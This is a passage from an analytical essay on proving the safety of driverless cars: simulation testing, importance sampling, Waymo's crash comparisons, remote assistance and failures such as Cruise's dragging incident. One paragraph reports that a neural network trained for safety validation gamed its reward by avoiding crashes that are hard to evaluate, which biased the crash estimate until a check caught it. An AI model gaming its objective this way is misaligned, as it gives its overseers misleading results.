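The laps also uncovered faults that nobody had planned to test. At one roundabout, Autoware tried to replan its path around an encroaching car and froze. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed scenario could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car on a side road, because its prediction module didn't account for the other driver's red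 light. The crash rate doesn't include laps in which the car got stuck, although stopping in an intersection with traffic can also cause crashes.

### Choosing 118 cases from 33 million miles

The fourteen scenarios are still engineers' choices. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (2026), a study led from Virginia Tech, Qian, Xu and colleagues instead chose cases from recorded human driving. They drew about 300,000 random 15-second segments from SHRP2, the American study of volunteers on public roads. After removing those with unsuitable or missing data, they had 55,920 ordinary segments and 90 crashes. They described each with 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the closest distance to another vehicle. An algorithm then selected 118 cases.

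The algorithm first picks 118 cases that differ as much as possible from one another, then weights each one so that the weighted set resembles the full collection. Of the 118 cases, 77 come from the most unusual 1% of driving, including all six from the most unusual 0.01%. A random selection would consist almost entirely of dull driving, while a selection of only the most extreme segments would misrepresent how people normally drive.

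A car's score is its estimated crash rate divided by the human rate, which was 90 crashes in 33 million miles, so a score of 1 means human level. Qian and colleagues describe two imaginary cars that each crash in five of the 118 cases. One crashes only on bumpy stretches with few vehicles nearby, which are rare, and scores 0.0001. The other crashes in common kinds of traffic and scores 13.9. Both cars would pass a simple test that required them to avoid crashing in 95% of cases.

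The weighting is an improvement on a simple pass mark, but the scores are hard to believe. A score of 0.0001 means that a car that crashed five times in 118 short tests is 10,000 times safer than people. A car that passed all 118 would score zero, although so few trials can't show that its crash rate is anywhere near zero. The second car's score, 13.9 times the human rate, also seems far too low. Three of its failures have weights above 0.02, so if the weights are shares of driving, these cases make up at least 6% of it. A car that crashed in 6% of all 15-second segments would crash about every four minutes, which is far worse than 13.9 times the human rate. The formula scales down every failure to correct for the extra crashes in the collection, including failures in ordinary driving, which needed no correction.

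Qian and colleagues checked the method by applying it to the human drivers, who should score 1. The drivers scored 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The check succeeded, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a car at human level from one that is twice as safe or twice as dangerous.

The 48 numbers come from radar and motion sensors, so the algorithm treats two segments with the same speeds and distances as identical, even if one was driven at noon and the other into a setting sun. The collection also omits single-vehicle crashes, partly on the grounds that driverless cars avoid the human errors that cause them. But driverless cars have made perception errors too, and Cummings notes that Waymo's vehicles have run into poles and gates.

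Giving people and machines the same cases is still a sound idea. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*, Feng Guo, one of the researchers, points to a selection bias in early road data, because companies choose safe places for their first deployments. He would put the cars in situations like those that ordinary drivers face. A next step might be a library of cases shared across the industry. Part of it would have to stay secret, since developers could otherwise train on the test cases. Liu and colleagues reduce that risk by varying the traffic on every lap.

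### A grid of 115,200 cells

Both groups say little about light and weather. Liu and colleagues limited their test to daytime driving under sunny or cloudy skies. A simple grid shows what happens when a certifier includes more conditions. Suppose it has 6 sun heights, 12 sun directions, 5 kinds of weather, 4 road surfaces, 10 types of object and 8 poses for each object:

6 × 12 × 5 × 4 × 10 × 8 = 115,200 combinations

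Showing 95% reliability takes 59 trials without a failure, and repeating that in every cell of the grid takes 6.8 million trials. At five minutes a trial, one track operating day and night would need 65 years. A reliability of 95% would also be far too low a standard for detecting pedestrians. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 such trials per cell, or 34 million in total.

Testers don't have to test every combination in the grid, because some are impossible or barely matter. If they draw conditions at random, in the proportions customers will meet them, 59 trials without a failure are enough to show 95% reliability for that mixture. But a sample of 59 would probably include no one lying on a wet road under a low sun, so it couldn't show whether the car fails there.

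Another shortcut is to test every pair of conditions together at least once. This takes at least 120 trials, because the 12 sun directions and 10 object types alone form 120 pairs. Covering every set of three takes at least 960 trials, which is still manageable, but one trial per combination can reveal only faults that occur almost every time. Testing only pairs would also miss some failures that depend on three conditions, such as the shadow that runs exactly along a lane line, which requires a particular sun height, sun direction and barrier.

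Weapons developers also face a multiplying number of test conditions. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, considers comprehensive testing impractical or impossible for systems that keep learning, because their response to the same input can change over time. Even a complete set of test results for such a weapon would describe only the version tested. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* instead supports a licensing scheme based on evidence.

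Simulation is the obvious way to run this many trials. If each one takes ten seconds of computing, a thousand processors can finish all 6.8 million in 19 hours. The tester can also choose the sun's position, and the trials can't injure anyone.

### Making rare crashes common

Estimating a crash rate is harder than filling the grid, even in simulation, because a good driver crashes so seldom. Let p be the chance of a crash in one encounter and r the margin of error as a share of p. At 95% confidence, the number of simulated encounters needed is about

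n = (1.96 / r)² / p

Estimating a one-in-a-million chance to within 20% takes 96 million encounters. Detailed simulations of whole trips are slow. The 3,500 laps of simulated Mcity took about 936 hours on several cloud servers. At that pace, 96 million laps would take about 2,900 years.

Importance sampling reduces the number. The tester makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation than on the road, then counts each resulting crash as only a fraction of a crash. If P(x) is the probability of a sequence of events x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation, a crash in that sequence gets the weight

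W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulated encounters.

Suppose every crash starts with another driver running a red light, which happens in one encounter in 10,000 on the road. In the simulation, the tester makes it happen in one encounter in 10, so each crash has a weight of 1/1,000. If 96,000 simulated encounters produce 96 crashes, the weights add up to 0.096, and dividing by 96,000 gives a crash rate of one in a million encounters. The tester has reached the same 20% margin with a thousandth as many encounters.

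The estimate is accurate only if the weights are right. If real drivers run that light once in 2,000 encounters, each crash should have counted as 1/200 of a crash, and the estimate is five times too low. Running more simulations would narrow the margin of error without correcting this mistake.

The altered simulation must also be able to produce every kind of crash that can happen in the original, because any kind it can't produce is counted as zero risk. A crash that remains possible can still be missed if the tester didn't think to make it more frequent. Suppose half the risk, or one crash in two million encounters, comes from a manoeuvre that the simulation leaves at its natural frequency. In 96,000 encounters, there is a 95% chance that this crash never occurs, in which case the tester will report about half the true rate. The method is still correct on average, because the crash would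 count a thousand times more than the others on the rare occasions when it did occur. But a certifier who runs the test only once will probably get the lower figure.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, showed that a neural network can learn which events to make more frequent. The surrounding vehicles in their simulator drive normally almost all the time, but at selected moments the one best placed to create a hazard makes a risky move, such as cutting in, with a probability the network has learned.

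Training the network was the hard part, because almost all simulated driving ends without a crash and the network learns nothing from it. The researchers discarded the moments when the other vehicles' choices made no real difference to the risk of a crash. In one experiment, this removed 80.5% of the simulated trips entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress. Michigan Engineering (2023) explained that the method produces more rare events in less time, which makes testing much cheaper.

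The basic experiment was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in normal simulated traffic, and about once in 310 in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in normal traffic and about 91,000 in the trained traffic, a 2,100-fold reduction.

Crashes had become about 20,000 times more frequent, so the saving in drives was only a tenth of what equal weights would have given. In practice, some crashes count for much more than others, and averaging them out takes extra drives. The thousandfold example above is therefore an ideal case.

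Feng and colleagues could check their shortcut because they also ran 234 million drives in normal traffic. The two estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment, both overall and for different types and severities of crash. The network was rewarded for reducing the scatter in the estimates, which it could do by avoiding crashes that are difficult to evaluate. When the researchers let it collect its own training data, the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. The check caught this error, which a certifier with only the fast result could not have noticed. The researchers fixed it by collecting the data with a fixed rule instead.

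The researchers then tested a real Lincoln, running an earlier version of Autoware, on two empty tracks. The other vehicles existed only in the simulator, which exchanged position data with the car by radio. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 156 tests on a highway track and 117 at Mcity, compared with more than 20 million on each track in normal simulated traffic. For these runs, the researchers simplified their model of how other drivers behave, so the two crash rates are for simplified traffic.

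The later Mcity assessment uses the same principle and multiplies the probability of a predicted collision by 3,000, up to a fixed limit. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) treats dense reinforcement learning as one of the established ways to expose failures.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the fast simulation produces the same result on average as the slow one. Importance sampling can't show whether the slow simulation's results match those on the road.

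### The simulation-to-reality gap

An earlier paper from the Michigan group, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, describes realistic sensor input as one of two essential parts of a simulated driving environment. Liu and colleagues likewise trace the gap between simulation and reality to two sources, sensor data and the behaviour of other people.

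Glare is one example of why sensor data are hard to simulate. A simulator has to reproduce the flare and saturated pixels that a low sun causes in a particular camera, and add the random noise that a real sensor produces in dark areas of the image. The image may look perfect to a person and still be wrong for the test, because a neural network can react to differences that people don't notice.

Inaccurate simulation can make a car look better or worse than it is. A car that would miss a pedestrian in real glare will pass if the simulated glare is too clean, and a good car may fail if the simulation contains artificial edges that no real camera would record. Even when the overall miss rates match, the failures may differ. A car could miss 2% of pedestrians both on the road and in simulation, but miss people in dark clothes on the road and people near bright windows in the simulator, so engineers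 relying on the simulator would fix the wrong fault.

Testing a real car in virtual traffic avoids some of these problems, because its brakes, tyres and steering are real. The Michigan researchers can also insert virtual vehicles into the live camera picture and adjust their lighting, but real sunlight can't reflect off a virtual car and dazzle the camera. Their system can add artificial rain, snow and fog, but the crash rates that Feng and colleagues reported account only for other vehicles and road layout.

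The human drivers in standard traffic simulators never crash, because traffic engineers designed the simulators to study congestion. Liu and colleagues added human error by giving each simulated driver a small probability of failing to notice other vehicles, signals or signs for a while. They adjusted these probabilities to fit five years of Michigan crash data. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data, and the researchers present this agreement as confirmation that the simulator is realistic.

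The agreement confirms very little, because Liu and colleagues had tuned the simulator to the same data. It could still be wrong about other places. A better check would be to tune the simulator on data from some cities and test how well it predicts crashes in others. They also had no real data on traffic density, speeds and waiting times to compare with their simulation.

Passing the better check would show only that a simulator predicts how people crash into each other. A certifier needs to know how people crash into a driverless car, and they may behave differently around one that brakes for no visible reason or waits too long at a junction. Measuring that crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 real crashes. A car as safe as the average driver would have to drive roughly 29 million miles to have that many, which is the kind of road testing the simulation was meant to avoid.

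The problem is worse for weapons. Combat simulators have no equivalent of Michigan's crash records for tuning how enemies and civilians behave, and an enemy will deliberately act in ways the designers didn't expect.

### What simulation misses

Cummings argued in 2026 that militaries which test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover their hidden failures. Her evidence comes from driverless cars in San Francisco. She divides their crashes into four categories and finds that developers had anticipated only the two smallest, missed detections and bad plans. The two largest emerged once the cars were on real roads. In one, the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and somebody hits it from behind. In the other, the car responds badly when somebody else does something unexpected.

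The Mcity simulation could not reveal false detections because it gave the planner the true position of every object. A simulator with artificial camera images could produce false detections, but only if its shadows and reflections caused the same errors in the network as real ones do.

The second kind is a weaker example for her, because the Michigan simulators generate people doing unexpected things. They exposed Autoware's weakness against drivers who don't yield, as well as the car that froze at the roundabout. Simulation can therefore reveal some hidden failures in planning, but the San Francisco crashes show that the simulations developers had used by then were not enough.

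Cummings concludes that governments should invest in physical test ranges, but her evidence supports that only indirectly, because the surprises came from public roads, where nobody had arranged the encounters. On a range, as in a simulator, somebody decides what to stage. A range has real sunlight, dirt and sensors, so it should reveal perception failures that a simulator misses. It is less likely to reveal how a frightened or impatient stranger reacts to the machine. Ordinary traffic can reveal those reactions to a car, but a weapon has no equivalent in peacetime.

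### Learned simulators

The main technical reply to such criticism is to learn the simulator from data as well. Engineers train a model on recordings from real cars to generate new scenes that resemble them, instead of writing rules for light and drivers' mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest adding NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos, which can simulate sensor data, so that the Mcity test can include perception. They also see potential in world models, which are networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. Qian and colleagues propose generating many variations of each case that a car fails, to get stronger statistical evidence from a small set of cases.

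Training simulators on recorded driving should help with the problems that rules handle badly. A model trained on thousands of hours of driving into the sun can reproduce a particular camera's flare without anyone working out the optics. It might also capture habits of human drivers that nobody has put into a formula. But Liu and colleagues (2025) still considered it a significant challenge to simulate human driving accurately over long periods.

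A learned simulator has the same weaknesses as other learned functions. It is most reliable for ordinary driving, where data is plentiful, but certifiers need it most for rare events. If the recordings contain few people lying in the road at dusk, the model has to generate their appearance from little data, much as developers of target recognition have to invent overhead views of missiles. If the car's perception system was trained on the same recordings as the simulator, the two may also share the same gaps, and the simulator would then seldom test the car on anything it had not learned to handle.

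Developers can directly measure part of the agreement between the simulator and the road by recording a real drive, recreating it in the simulator and comparing what the car does in each. By the zero-failure rule, 299 matched pairs without a disagreement would show that the two agree at least 99% of the time under those conditions. This takes little enough work to repeat for glare, rain and darkness, and for every new camera. These comparisons test a simulator much better than checking whether its pictures look real or whether its total crash rate matches the data used to tune it. The UN regulations on driverless systems have their own rules for simulated evidence.

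Agreement of 99% is still far too low for estimating a crash rate. Suppose a car truly crashes once in a million encounters, and the simulator shows half of those crashes as safe passes. The simulator and reality disagree about only one encounter in two million, so 299 matched pairs would almost never reveal the error, yet the simulated crash rate is half the real one. Finding the error requires records of real crashes and near-crashes to recreate. A company with a large fleet on the road has these records and can check whether its simulator would have predicted those events before relying on it for the next software version. A company seeking approval for its first driverless car has no such records, and neither does a regulator who wants to check the simulator without depending on the company's data.

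## What the road record of driverless cars shows

Waymo has the largest record of driverless travel on public roads. Its published data show that by the end of June 2026 its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, too few for a firm comparison, but also hundreds of injury crashes. Anyone who claims that a machine can't be shown to drive better than people has to explain what is wrong with comparing injury crashes.

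### Waymo's own comparison

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers after 56.7 million driverless miles, in a peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

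That last figure was based on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes over the same distance at the rate Waymo now uses for them, 0.21 per million miles, so Waymo's cars must have had about two. With so few, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 40% to 98%.

The mileage has since grown almost fivefold, which narrows the range. The intervals below come from applying the standard formula for rare events to the crash counts, and do not include any uncertainty in the human rate.

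| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94 to 98%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84 to 97%) |
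| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74 to 94%) |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36 to 58%) |

These numbers depend on how comparable the human drivers are. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which for years covered even the slightest contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a minor collision, so Waymo concentrates on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which are easier to identify in both sets of records.

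The human figures come from state crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

A poorly matched comparison can show a large difference where none exists. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the types of serious crashes that driverless and human-driven cars had, counting a tow as one sign that a crash was serious. By that measure, backing crashes made up ten times as large a share for the driverless cars. But companies tow their own cars even after trivial bumps if the car can't resume driving itself. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious backing crashes remained.

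### How far the reductions could shrink

Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of human injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 697, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Some correction is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

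In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. It got this number from the difference between the two columns, 841 injury crashes, by assuming one injured person per crash. "At least" is too strong, because without the correction for under-reporting the difference is about 514 crashes.

Empty cars are a bigger problem, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be injured. In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, somebody was injured in 44% of crashes when the driverless car was occupied, 14% when it was empty, and 28% overall. If having someone always on board raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion, its 183 would become about 285, and the reduction would be 72%. Also dropping the under-reporting correction would lower the reduction to 59%. The calculation is rough because occupied and empty cars drive at different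 times and on different routes, but its assumptions are unfavorable to Waymo and the reduction is still large.

Adjusting for empty cars makes sense for someone choosing between a taxi and a robotaxi. But for a city counting its injured, an empty car that injures nobody is a real benefit, unless the empty driving adds enough traffic to cancel it.

Two other uncertainties are smaller. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so the count of three may rise. Even ten such crashes would be 83% below the human figure. Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because mileage estimates are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than other cars do, which seems likely, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

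### Outside checks

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation supported by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. It reduces 1,692 federal reports to 977 separate incidents, then excludes those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving.

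For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

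The sorting was subjective, but only large errors in it would reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 incidents with driverless Waymo cars. Waymo would reach the human rate only if 139 of those, or 45%, belonged in the count. Across all companies, the federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the rejected incidents. If the same share of Waymo's rejected incidents were added back, its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

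The results differed by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

In San Francisco, Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and the suburbs. Waymo's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for under-reporting accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest presumably comes from concentrating on the dense streets where Waymo drives. Concentrating on those streets is sensible, but it makes much of the 90% reduction Waymo reports in the city depend on a model of where crashes happen. Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 is only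 47% lower than the regional figure.

The IIHS study is also too small to show much about people outside cars. It found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 86% reduction in Waymo's own much larger record.

The check is also not fully independent. Waymo supplied the mileage, because no national rule requires companies to report it, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify crashes from those descriptions and compared the results with the recorded point of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact point indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only 7 of them that way, even though its instructions were to go by contact alone. The same descriptions may mislead people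 less often, but a certifier would do better to work from the recorded data.

Insurance claims data do not depend on the descriptions. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those of human drivers from the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving latest-generation cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All four reductions were statistically significant.

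The second comparison addresses Koopman and Widen's worry that driverless fleets look safe only because their cars are new. Judging by the figures, people in the newest cars have about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, which explains only a small part of the difference. Liability claims also favour Waymo in another way, because they mostly count harm that somebody blames on the insured car. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the crash will often be missing from the claims data.

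A smaller study, independent of Waymo, examined 1.24 million driverless miles in San Francisco up to February 2024. Jäger and colleagues, who work for a German consultancy, found 21 crashes and judged Waymo's car at fault in five. By the rate they used, human ride-hail drivers would have caused about 40 over that distance. At most two of the five carried a meaningful risk of injury, compared with about seven expected of the human drivers. Even that small number is enough to show at 95% confidence that Waymo was no worse.

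None of this evidence applies to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco, where Waymo had reported about a million miles and Cruise about three quarters of a million. Cruise had more crashes per mile than Waymo in the same city. Most other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

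There is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than average human drivers. Estimates of their crash rate range from about half the human rate to a small fraction of it, depending on the method and the city. Because the methods have different weaknesses, a flaw in one would not discredit all the estimates.

### Half of the crashes, fewer crashes

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) attributes about half of the driverless crashes reported in California in 2023 to possible false detections, 33% to unexpected actions by other people, 10% to missed detections and 7% to planning mistakes. In the crashes attributed to possible false detections, another driver hits the driverless car from behind. Cummings notes that only about 30% of human crashes are of this kind and calls the difference a cause for concern.

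A share of crashes is not a rate per mile. If a driver stops having every kind of crash except one, that kind will make up 100% of the driver's crashes without becoming any more frequent. The IIHS figures show this happening. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars in 13 of its 64 crashes, or 20%, counting only crashes between two vehicles. For human drivers the share was 11%. By share, then, Waymo looks almost twice as bad. The rates per mile point the other way:

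| Rear-end crashes between two vehicles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |

Waymo's cars were probably hit from behind less often than cars driven by people, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars hardly ever hit the car in front.

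Waymo's newer data support Cummings more than this table does. The 48% reduction in rear-end injury crashes covers both crashes in which Waymo's car hit another vehicle and crashes in which it was hit. Each crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers would have been struck in about half of their 169 crashes, or 85. Jang found that driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times one hits them. If that ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car in about 78 of them, which is only slightly below 85. The 85 also includes a correction for under-reporting. Without that correction, the human figure would be about 58, and Waymo's cars would be getting hit more often than human drivers are.

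This estimate is rough because Jang's ratio comes from a different set of crashes. But it suggests that Waymo has reduced most kinds of injury crash by 80% or more and this kind very little.

Drivers have limited control over whoever is behind them, so even a perfect driver might be rear-ended about as often as anyone else. Alternatively, the cars might be braking for shadows. Both explanations predict roughly the same number of crashes. Jang saw no sign of abrupt braking, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65%. This seems to me weak evidence against abrupt braking, since a car that brakes suddenly for a shadow may well still be moving when the next car hits it. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need the sensor recordings, to see whether anything was in the road.

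Crash reports also usually lack the evidence to fully support Cummings's label. She calls the false detections "possible" and writes that their cause is unknown, though she cites some evidence for shadows and suspects low sun. Her sample comes from 2023, when Cruise was still operating in San Francisco, so it mixes two fleets with different records. The sample is still useful as a list of faults to look for. A false detection is a fault even if the car has few crashes overall, and it could do more harm on a faster road.

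### Cars with human help

Cummings's objection about remote operators would apply no matter how low the crash rate fell. She writes that these operators either interpret difficult scenes and tell the car how to move or take over and drive it from a remote cockpit, and she calls the result human-assisted driving. Waymo described its remote staff in a 2024 blog post as lending "a helping hand" to cars that drive autonomously.

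Both descriptions can be true. Passengers and pedestrians have no reason to care whether the car or its remote staff prevented a crash, so the dispute matters only when someone wants to credit the software alone.

The software must do most of the last-second avoidance, because a car at 25 mph covers about 37 feet every second and a remote helper has to wait for the video to arrive before starting to react. Helpers can do more earlier on. If a car stops in front of a confusing set of cones and a helper tells it which side is open, it avoids the conflict that a worse guess would have caused. Some of Waymo's advantage may come from such help, but the crash record can't show how much.

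Federal crash reports don't consistently identify who or what was driving. For crashes without a driver on board, Waymo lists the operator type as "none", while Cruise listed a remote operator. The form doesn't distinguish between advising a car remotely and steering it remotely. Jang found that, of the crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024, 455 came from Waymo and one came from another company. Teoh and colleagues want the reports to state who or what was in control just before the impact, and to separate remote driving from remote assistance.

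Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco recorded 14 disengagements in the 1.24 million miles that Jäger and colleagues examined, or about one every 89,000 miles. A car that requests advice from a person, receives it and carries on has not disengaged, so this low rate doesn't show how often people advise the cars.

A certificate for the car and its helpers together would have to specify details that a crash rate does not include: how many cars each helper looks after, what commands the helper can give, and what a car does when its connection fails. A company that later doubled the number of cars per helper would be changing the certified system, just as it would by replacing the software.

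Cummings is mainly concerned with weapons, which she says move too fast for people to oversee meaningfully. Her objection is sound for weapons, because a safety record achieved with human help is poor evidence of how safely a machine will operate without that help.

### What the counts missed

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street at night and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Cummings, the robotaxi detected her and braked hard but still hit her, and she fell underneath. It had no sensors covering the area beneath it. It pulled over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

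The car's accelerometers registered a collision just after its camera had detected a pedestrian, so the software could have inferred where she was. Cummings adds that the car had predicted the collision at least seven seconds in advance, yet it sped up and did not sound its horn. A cautious person would probably have slowed down, and few drivers who had just hit someone would have moved the car without looking for her.

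Pulling over after a collision is normally the right thing to do, which may be why nobody noticed the fault. The tests described earlier would not have detected it either, since the Mcity driving test scores only whether a collision happens and ignores what the car does next. A table of crash rates counts the whole event as one serious-injury crash that a human driver started.

Cruise ended its driverless operations that month and never recovered. In 2024 it accepted a consent order from NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. Every comparison based on federal reports assumes that companies file complete ones. Waymo argues that it is highly unlikely to have left out any injury crash, and the penalties for being caught are serious, but the Cruise case shows that companies do not always report fully.

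Waymo's trouble with school buses showed up even less in the statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove around such buses, and Waymo recalled its entire fleet over this in late 2025. Cummings reports no injuries, so a regulator who looked only at injury crashes would have missed the problem until a car hit a child. This makes Koopman and Widen's hypothetical fleet, which had an excellent record but rolled through stop signs, fairly realistic.

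An examiner could have found this fault in an afternoon on a test track with one parked bus, because it didn't depend on a rare combination of events. The NTSB has since begun investigating a different incident, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

Tesla's case concerns perception. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. These conditions blind cameras, which the software depends on. The software is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise, so the crashes are not direct evidence about driverless fleets. Cummings also reports lawsuits against Tesla in the United States and Australia over cars that brake when nothing is in their way.

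The four crashes can't be turned into a rate because nobody has published how many miles Teslas drive into the sun. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis may drive more at night, but nobody outside the company can tell because Waymo hasn't published its mileage by light level. Abdel-Aty and Ding, in a 2024 study that Jang summarises, matched crashes of automated cars in California with human ones by their circumstances, and found automated crashes 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Their data combine driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, so driver-assistance systems may account for most of the excess. A car can have a very low overall crash rate and still perform poorly in one kind of light.

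### What carries over to the next car

Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas with no appreciable snow, but the company is expanding beyond those conditions. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon start driverless operations in Denver, which gets snow, as well as Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In August it said that driverless tests on freeways in Dallas would begin soon. It is also fitting its system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. The existing record is encouraging for all of these changes, but it includes no driving in snow, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

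The software has also changed. The 271 million miles combine every version that Waymo has used since it began driverless service, and the published comparison doesn't separate them. Each version may well be better than the last, but a certificate based on the total wouldn't show how well the current version drives.

A record this large is better suited to monitoring. Waymo's cars now drive roughly 16 million miles a month and, at their present rate, have about 11 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, the company would probably notice within a month or two. The cars normally have one serious-injury crash every five or six months. If an update made them as dangerous as average human drivers, they would have about three a month. A regulator who received the data promptly could stop the fleet after a few weeks, though by then several people would have been badly hurt.

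Monitoring would work less well for a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Suppose an update made the cars ten times as likely to injure somebody in dense fog, and fog accounted for one mile in 500. If fog had previously been no more dangerous than other conditions, total injury crashes would rise by less than 2%. Nobody would notice that in the monthly count, but someone might find the fault by reading the individual crash reports, which is how most of the faults above were discovered.

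Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for Waymo's future locations or for other companies, and that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo doesn't treat its crash record as proof of safety either. It uses a safety case to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release, then checks the crash data after release to see whether that decision was right.

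## What military trials and combat use show

Robotaxis produce performance data on every trip, but most weapons sit in storage until a war starts, so armed forces have to get nearly all of their evidence from tests they arrange beforehand.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter in a report by scientific advisers to the US government, describes how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) has traditionally tested weapons. Suppose a missile has to find trucks. In the laboratory, engineers test its parts, including the seeker, the sensor and computer in the missile's nose. In developmental testing, specialists then check the parts, the software and the assembled missile against the contract. If the seeker must pick out a truck at five kilometres, they fly it towards a truck and measure the distance at which it does so.

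In the operational test that follows, ordinary crews use the missile under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. The testers want to know whether the crews can carry out their mission. A missile that meets every requirement in its contract can still fail this test, for instance because crews need too long to aim it, and it then goes back to the engineers.

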